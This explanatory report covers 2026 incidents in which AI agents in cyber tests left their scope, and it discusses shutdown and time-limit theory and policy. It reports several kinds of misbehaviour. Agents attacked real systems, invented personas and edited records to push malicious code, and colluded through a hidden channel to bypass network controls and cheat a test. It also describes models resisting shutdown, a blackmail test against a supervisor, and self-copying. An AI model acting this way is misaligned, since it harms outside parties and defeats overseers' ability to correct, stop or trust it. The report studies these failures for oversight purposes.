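Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. The companies' first mistake explains why all three models began attacking real systems, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing what it had reached. Anthropic also says that the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its package was not the behavior the company wants, whatever the model believed. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has said that METR, an independent organization that evaluates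 AI systems, will review the incidents.

### Unclear limits in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between July 25 and 28, 2026, but its agents had internet access by design. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing two simulated networks and gave agents this access to download tools and to test what a capable human attacker could do. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity.

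In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organizations. The runs break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get people to run malicious files. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team then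 noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The scope was unclear because AISI had not "explicitly told" the agents "what they were prohibited from doing on the internet," as it put it in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI says it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. It admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models became more capable.

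In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt also made the problem worse by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

Ambiguity therefore explains only part of the agent's conduct. A person hired to attack a simulated network would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior," after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. AISI describes the evidence as mixed and is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent knew they were real when it acted, its conduct was closer to a knowing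 violation.

### What the test percentages measure

The 10 runs are 8.2 percent of the 122, but that figure depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 left its scope in 21 percent of its runs, while the five other models never did. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Every run with an unsanctioned action came from a single evaluation, on a difficult task that called for hacking.

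These percentages do not estimate how often an agent would leave its scope in ordinary customer use, where the classifiers would be in place, the instructions would be different and the task would usually have nothing to do with hacking.

Ordinary use could produce more incidents than testing even at a far lower rate, because customers run many more tasks than test laboratories do. After the July incident, AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing but could not yet say how likely such behavior was elsewhere.

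### Knowing violations at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had a much clearer scope. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was told to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

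Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model, to be very persistent.

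Agents began leaving messages for each other in a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got around the network controls, used credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, and entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

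Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized that what they were doing was unethical and outside their scope. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Accounts published before the investigation had left open whether the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating, and a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

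OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions to the test from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents had already calculated the secret texts they were supposed to capture, but expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the texts and passed. The agents were right, however, about what their instructions prohibited.

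OpenAI staff had several chances to stop this earlier. By the end of May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message system and gain forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. After agents overloaded the software service on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

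OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack while it was happening. Most of the agents that were exchanging messages stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until July 20, and then it stopped the tests.

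The independent investigation also has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from what they published. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to examine about 1,300 very long records. They caught it making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Still, the main finding about scope is based on reasoning that many agents wrote in plain language, and OpenAI also describes the agents' behavior as misaligned.

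### Which limit addresses which failure

The three kinds of failure call for different limits:

| Failure | Instructions | Training | Limits outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the target | Help if they describe the environment correctly | Can teach the agent to test its belief and stop if unsure | Block the action whatever the agent believes |
| Ambiguous scope | Most direct remedy | Can fill gaps with ordinary rules, such as not deceiving strangers | Force somebody to decide what is on the list |
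| Knowing violation | Weak alone, because the agent already knows the rule | Addresses the cause, but may fail in new situations | Block the action unless the agent finds a way around |

Better instructions would probably have prevented much of what happened in Anthropic's tests. The company thinks Claude likely would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope. Such a list still needs a rule for systems it doesn't mention. The safest rule is to stop and ask, though this makes an agent less independent and therefore less useful.

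In AISI's tests, a ban on contacting real people would have removed the ambiguity, but it might have worked less well in the runs where the agent believed it could not finish the task within the intended scope. In such cases, the operator should also tell the agent that it may report a task as impossible, and should not score that answer as a failure when it is true. AISI now plans to check that the intended route to a solution works before running a test.

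OpenAI's agents had clear instructions and broke them, so the remedy has to come from training or from controls outside the model. OpenAI says it is training its models not to seek unauthorized access or exploit weaknesses in scoring. It is also restricting its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. It puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should not breach both. The layers are separate because agents had used one shared service both to exchange messages and to reach the internet.

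In all three cases, the limit outside the agents failed or was missing. Anthropic wrongly believed its test machines had no internet access. AISI deliberately allowed access, although it already used detailed network controls in other evaluations. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents found another route. The last case is the hardest to fix because the models were being tested on their ability to find flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI argues that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. These positions are compatible, since a developer can use both training and containment without relying on either alone.

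A developer who cannot make a model keep to its scope can also stop running it. OpenAI reports that on July 25 it stopped running the research model behind most of the attack, and that it also stopped models derived from it. The attack happened during testing, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model, so withholding it from customers would not have been enough.

### Agents that stop by themselves

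An agent's judgment can also make it safer than fixed code. Stuxnet's leftover code for the 417 controllers had no way to detect that its check was missing. Anthropic's research model found evidence that nobody had told it to look for, interpreted it correctly and stopped.

This ability matters most when the operator has made the mistake. Suppose a tester had added the fictional company's name to an allowlist as a web address, not knowing that a real company owned it. The allowlist would have let every attack through. An agent that read the company's website might have noticed that the business was real. Neither an allowlist nor a target fingerprint written before release could have detected that.

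Training can also lead an agent to refuse for reasons its operator never wrote down. At least one of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, writing that another agent's activity there was malicious. But more than 90 percent of the agents already in contact with one another took part, so the refusal did not protect Hugging Face.

An agent's judgment can protect people only if the agent recognizes its mistake and then acts on that knowledge. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but reasoned that it was not. Anthropic says the pattern across its three models is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. AISI's tests give little support for a general trend, because Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took 17 of the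 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests.

Even if an agent correctly judges that a system is unauthorized, it may do so too late, because it may need to explore the system before it can tell whose it is. Anthropic's research model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before it decided to stop. An allowlist blocks the first connection to an unauthorized system.

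## Time limits and shutdown for AI agents

Stuxnet could not assess how much damage it had left to do, so it did not change its behavior as its kill date approached. An AI agent can read its deadline, estimate how much work remains and change its plan. If stopping on time would leave the task unfinished, delaying the stop or rushing the work may serve the agent's goal.

### How a deadline can change an agent's choices

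Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes it as the claim that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, one that an agent adopts because it helps with something else. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, put the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent can adopt this goal without fearing death or being told to survive, because it cannot complete most tasks after somebody switches it off.

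The same reasoning applies to a time limit. Suppose that an agent scores one point for finishing a job and nothing otherwise. It estimates a 60 percent chance of finishing by the deadline and a 90 percent chance with one more day. A successful delay is then worth

0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points.

If an attempt at delay works only half the time, it is worth 0.15. The agent will prefer to try unless something else in its goal, such as a penalty for ignoring the limit, outweighs that gain. (An agent "prefers" an outcome here if it tends to choose the actions that lead to it.)

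A time limit can also make an agent rush, even if the agent obeys the limit exactly. If an agent has one day left, a careful method might have a 20 percent chance of finishing in time, while a quicker method that skips the safety checks has a 60 percent chance. An agent rewarded only for finishing will choose the quicker method, though it might have chosen the careful one with a week left. So although a shorter lifetime gave Duqu less time to spy, it can make an AI agent more reckless while it runs.

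One reply is that an agent need not value its task beyond the deadline. For example, an operator can ask it to repair as many files as possible by six o'clock and give no credit for later repairs. Extra time is then worthless to the agent, so it has no reason to delay the stop. This solves the first problem if the agent cannot change the clock that sets the deadline. It does not solve the second, because the agent's success now depends entirely on what it does before six. It is also hard to be sure that a trained model has adopted a goal that ends at the deadline. Developers usually want finished work, and training that rewards finishing may teach a model to value completion even after the deadline.

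Nate Soares and three colleagues tried to design the right goal directly in "Corrigibility" (2015). Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that does not resist correction or shutdown by its operators. The philosopher David Thorstad, Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Soares and his colleagues set for it:

- The system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
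- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

They adjusted the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. If continuing to run is worth 10 points, the designer also awards 10 for being switched off. With an award of 9, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, and with 11 it would have a reason to seek it. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach at best produced an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent gains nothing by resisting shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair a broken off switch.

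Philosophers disagree about how much the goal-based argument proves. Thorstad points out that self-preservation can help an agent achieve one goal without helping with its goals as a whole. An agent that also values what people want may lose more by ignoring a stop order than it gains by finishing its task.

Thorstad makes a related objection to a mathematical version of the argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023). They assumed that training fixes an agent's values only in the situations it has met, and that in a new situation every set of values consistent with the training is equally likely. Any set that favors shutdown in the new situation can then be turned into an equally likely set that favors staying on, by swapping the value of being off with the value of some state the agent can keep returning to. This holds if the agent cares enough about the future. At most half of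 the possible sets therefore favor shutdown, and the share falls as the number of such states grows. Thorstad replies that real models generalize, just as a person who has learned not to steal does not need to be taught again for each new kind of object.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that we learn little about how an actual agent will behave from what most rearrangements of its values would lead to. These are fair criticisms of the theorems, which describe whole populations of possible agents. They do less to weaken the modest claim that matters for a time limit, that an agent strongly trained to finish tasks has some reason to want more time, though whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it has learned.

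### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a way to give an agent an incentive to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action but is uncertain how valuable it is to a human. The robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth zero.

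Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 3 by deferring, which is the expected harm that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, because it expects 10 either way.

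Human mistakes can turn that zero into a loss. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let the human misjudge either kind of action with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 10(*p* − *e*), while acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). If *p* is above one half, waiting is better only when

*e* < 1 − *p*.

In words, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong.

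| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not stop just because the toddler presses a big red button.

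The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot must aim to maximize value for the human, whatever that turns out to be, describe its plan honestly, and actually wait for her choice. The model also assumes that there is only one decision and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this last assumption could bring the problem back, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

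The main criticism is that a robot's reason to defer depends on its uncertainty about what people want, and that reason shrinks as the robot learns more or merely becomes more confident. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, one agent considered whether its target might be real, convinced itself that it was not, and carried on. An agent this confident has little reason to wait for a human it thinks may be mistaken, even though the human's veto would be most useful then.

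Too much uncertainty also made the robot less useful in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance, because a robot that is too certain resists correction by an irrational human and one that is too uncertain keeps asking.

In the game, a kill date also differs from a human decision to switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by a person with being switched off by lightning. Lightning strikes regardless of whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to leave itself exposed. A date chosen months earlier is much closer to lightning than to a judgment about the current plan. In this model, an agent therefore has a better reason to accept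 a limit that somebody reviews and renews, as Duqu's operators could, than one that expires automatically. It might still respect a fixed date if it took the date as evidence that its operators had foreseen some harm in running longer.

### Thornley's proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that few kinds of agent would cooperate with shutdown. His agent faces a shutdown button that somebody may press, and it values running at 10 and being off at 0. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50 percent, so that choice is worth 5. Trying to prevent the press lowers the chance to 10 percent and is worth 9, while trying to cause the press raises it to 90 percent and is worth 1. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press. If it valued being off more than running, it would try to cause the press instead. Thornley proved that this holds for any agent whose preferences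 meet six conditions, most of them standard in decision theory.

One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after it has had the chance to interfere with the button, not about whether it interfered. Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it covers an agent whose operators have asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it there, but drops it when told to because the request changes which outcome it prefers. An agent may also infer from a request that its human has seen a danger it has missed. This reply works for agents that care what people ask of them, so a developer would first have to establish that an agent does.

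Thornley's own solution is an agent with "preferences only between same-length trajectories," or POST. Among runs that end on Tuesday, the agent prefers the one in which it gets most done, but it has no preference between a run that ends on Tuesday and one that ends on Friday. Adding finished work to the longer run does not make the agent prefer it, whereas with the balanced scores in "Corrigibility," one extra point would tip the agent toward resisting.

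Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, building on earlier work by Thornley. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train agents to collect coins in simple simulated mazes called gridworlds. The agent had a limited number of moves but could get more by stepping on a certain square. It earned less reward for repeating runs of the same length, so it could not do well by always choosing the longer one.

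Cullen and colleagues measured the result with two scores. Neutrality is high when the agent spreads its choices evenly over the available lengths. If Pr(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*, the score is

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

which for two lengths ranges from 0 to 1. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, then averages over the lengths. The following made-up case has a short run with one coin and a long run with ten:

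| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the long run | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Chooses the long run 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Chooses each run half the time | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

All three agents collect every coin available in the time they have. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible value on each score.

The bottom row illustrates Thorstad's objection, since the most neutral agent gives up almost half of the coins. The loss has no upper limit, because one can always put more coins in the long run. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of danger justifies it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful".

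This drawback would be easier to accept if the agent reliably stopped on time, but neutrality does not guarantee that. In the mazes, the agent could gain more time with an ordinary move, and a perfectly neutral agent makes that move half the time. The training removes a motive to fight for a longer run but does not teach the agent to respect a particular deadline. The agent also still has a reason to hurry, since it tries to do as much as possible within each run length. Collecting a few coins in a maze is also very different from the work a language model would do on a company's network.

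### Experiments with language models

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, tested how real models respond to shutdown. The published version appeared in 2026 as "Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs." Thorstad describes the study in detail and considers it the most comprehensive so far.

Thirteen leading models worked through a list of math problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

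In that first version, the models had an instruction to solve problems and a notice that something was about to interrupt them, but no instruction to accept the shutdown. Adding an instruction to comply cut the resistance rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction also gave shutdown priority over the current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent only after the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

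Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown. They repeated the test with three leading models and clearer instructions. In one version, they told the models to let the shutdown go ahead by continuing to the next problem. In another, they explained that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable system. The models did not resist in either version.

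The second version is more informative because a model that resisted in order to survive should have resisted harder after learning that it faced deletion. The models stopped resisting instead, which suggests that they had been trying to do what they took to be their job. This explanation does not fully account for Grok 4, which resisted in most runs even after an instruction that most people would find clear. A system that misreads its instructions also still keeps running after its operators have tried to stop it.

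Thorstad adds that the study covers a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that the problem lies largely with one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. In his view, most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He thinks the study gives little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe, where the request to stop would be urgent and the reasons plain. But a time limit on an ordinary job is much closer to what the Palisade researchers tested, because the agent gets a routine notice that time is up rather than an urgent plea.

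In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor would shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The designers had made blackmail easy, so the test shows what a model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often it would do so at work. It also illustrates how an agent that knows its deadline can use the remaining hours to try to prevent the shutdown.

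The rates for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are now about a year old and should not be applied to the models of late 2026. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) proposes broadening the tests by turning any trajectory, the record of an agent's steps through a task, into a shutdown test. This could help answer the complaint that so much of the evidence comes from one list of math problems.

### Credentials, computing power and copies

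An operator can also enforce a time limit from outside the agent by giving it a credential that expires. A server can refuse the credential after an hour, using its own clock rather than the agent's. Stuxnet relied on the infected computer's clock, but an agent with an expiring credential cannot extend its access through a wrong clock on its own machine or by deciding that the deadline does not apply.

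Who renews the credential matters most. An eight-hour job with a one-hour credential needs seven renewals. If software grants them automatically, the agent can work for as long as that software runs, and expiry mainly protects against lost or stolen credentials. If a person approves each one, she has seven chances to notice a problem but will be tempted to approve without looking. A sensible compromise is to renew automatically only while a separate monitor finds no activity outside the authorized scope, and to ask a person otherwise. In every case, the agent must have no control over the system that grants renewals.

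When a credential expires, the agent loses only the access that credential gave it. The agent can keep running, its changes remain, and any accounts it opened elsewhere stay open. If its task is unfinished, it may also look for another credential, as OpenAI's agents did.

Cutting off computing power is more thorough. Stuxnet ran for free on its victims' machines, but a leading language model needs expensive processors that somebody has to supply. Most agents depend on a model that a company hosts, and they stop when the company stops running it. An operator can therefore reserve processors for a day at a time and let the reservation lapse unless somebody extends it. This default works even when nobody has noticed a problem. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, so an emergency switch would not have helped during the attack.

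These advantages disappear if the model leaves its host. A model consists of a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable processors can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves might steal others. An agent might also copy its own. Suppose that each copy has a probability *s* of keeping its computing power through a monthly renewal, and that each starts *k* new copies during the month. The number of copies is then multiplied every month by

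*s*(1 + *k*).

If half of the copies lose their processors each month, each surviving copy has to start one new copy to keep the number steady. If only a tenth lose them, one new copy for every nine survivors is enough. Checks by companies that rent out processors could therefore shrink a population of copies even if no one finds every copy, but only if most of the copies depend on rented processors.

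The evidence that current models could sustain such growth is thin. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported in July 2026 that models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Attempting to copy itself is much easier for a model than doing all that growth requires, which is obtaining the weights, moving them, finding processors and paying for them every month. Success at one step in a test does not show that an agent could complete the rest while companies tried to stop it.

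Copies of an AI model are hard to delete for the same reasons that malware is hard to recall, but stored weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto processors. A developer can so keep a model in secure storage as evidence without leaving an agent running.

### Agents that a state wants to keep running

All of these outside limits assume that whoever supplies the agent is willing to enforce them. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, considers AI systems that could carry out a multi-stage cyber campaign by themselves. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes the report as putting such systems at the level of sophisticated criminal groups, and possibly higher. The report describes an expected capability and does not document a finished system.

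People who worked on the report write in another Just Security article that states have strong reasons to build such agents. They cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty targets. The group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. It also risked exposure by using an American company's service, and Anthropic could cut off its access.

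A state that ran a model on its own processors would not depend on a foreign host. It would pay for renewals itself and might find resistance to shutdown useful, because its opponents would be trying to shut the agent down. Its officials would then face a harder version of the malware designer's choice about kill switches. They would need an agent that obeys their stop orders, resists everyone else's, and can tell the two apart on a network where an opponent may be imitating them. A digital signature lets fixed code verify who sent a stop order, but it cannot make an agent with an unfinished task obey one.

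### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have proposed making shutdown a legal duty. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The draft text is dated July 13, before the disclosure. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a tracking page, listed the bill in August as under deliberation.

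The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could also require milder measures, such as slowing a system or switching to an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

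After a "covered incident," the department could order a company to act. Such incidents include:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does 100 million dollars of damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

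A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to 20 million dollars a day.

The bill counts only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the best-known case of 2026 might not qualify. One could argue that the exemption covers only tests in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the draft is unclear on this. The bill's duties also apply to technology that a company offers to others, so it is uncertain whether they would cover an internal research model like the one behind most of that attack.

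The bill would require a shutdown switch but no expiry date, so somebody would first have to notice the incident and decide to act. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators, but it would not have to find or delete copies. Semafor doubted that shutdown would be easy, because capable models might resist. Resistance should matter less when the company hosts the model, because it controls the processors, but the company could not shut down copies that somebody else is already running.

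### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for cyberspace

The US military already has a rule that combines a time limit with renewal. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to establish sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. Stuxnet's controller code would have failed this standard because it repeated its attacks with no known end and had no way to get operator input.

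But the 2023 directive exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had already excluded autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area, and its special reviews by senior officials, therefore do not apply to cyberspace capabilities, though cyber operations remain subject to the law of war and other military rules.

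The directive's text may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had disclosed little about which weapons had gone through the directive's review.

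No new version appears to have been published by early October 2026. The last published text contains the exemption, but it is uncertain whether an update has changed it or will.

Extending the time and area rule to cyberspace would require redefining "area". A commander can draw a boundary around a piece of ground, but an agent's area would be a list of systems, some of which it would discover only on reaching them. The requirement to stop or ask would be easier to carry over, although an agent behind an air gap could not ask and would have to stop.

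The question of time limits could soon extend beyond the armed forces. According to Just Security, the administration is probably open to private companies conducting AI-based cyber operations for the government, possibly with long-running agents. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Department of Defense and its components, so even without the cyberspace exemption, it would not by itself set a time limit for a company working for another agency.
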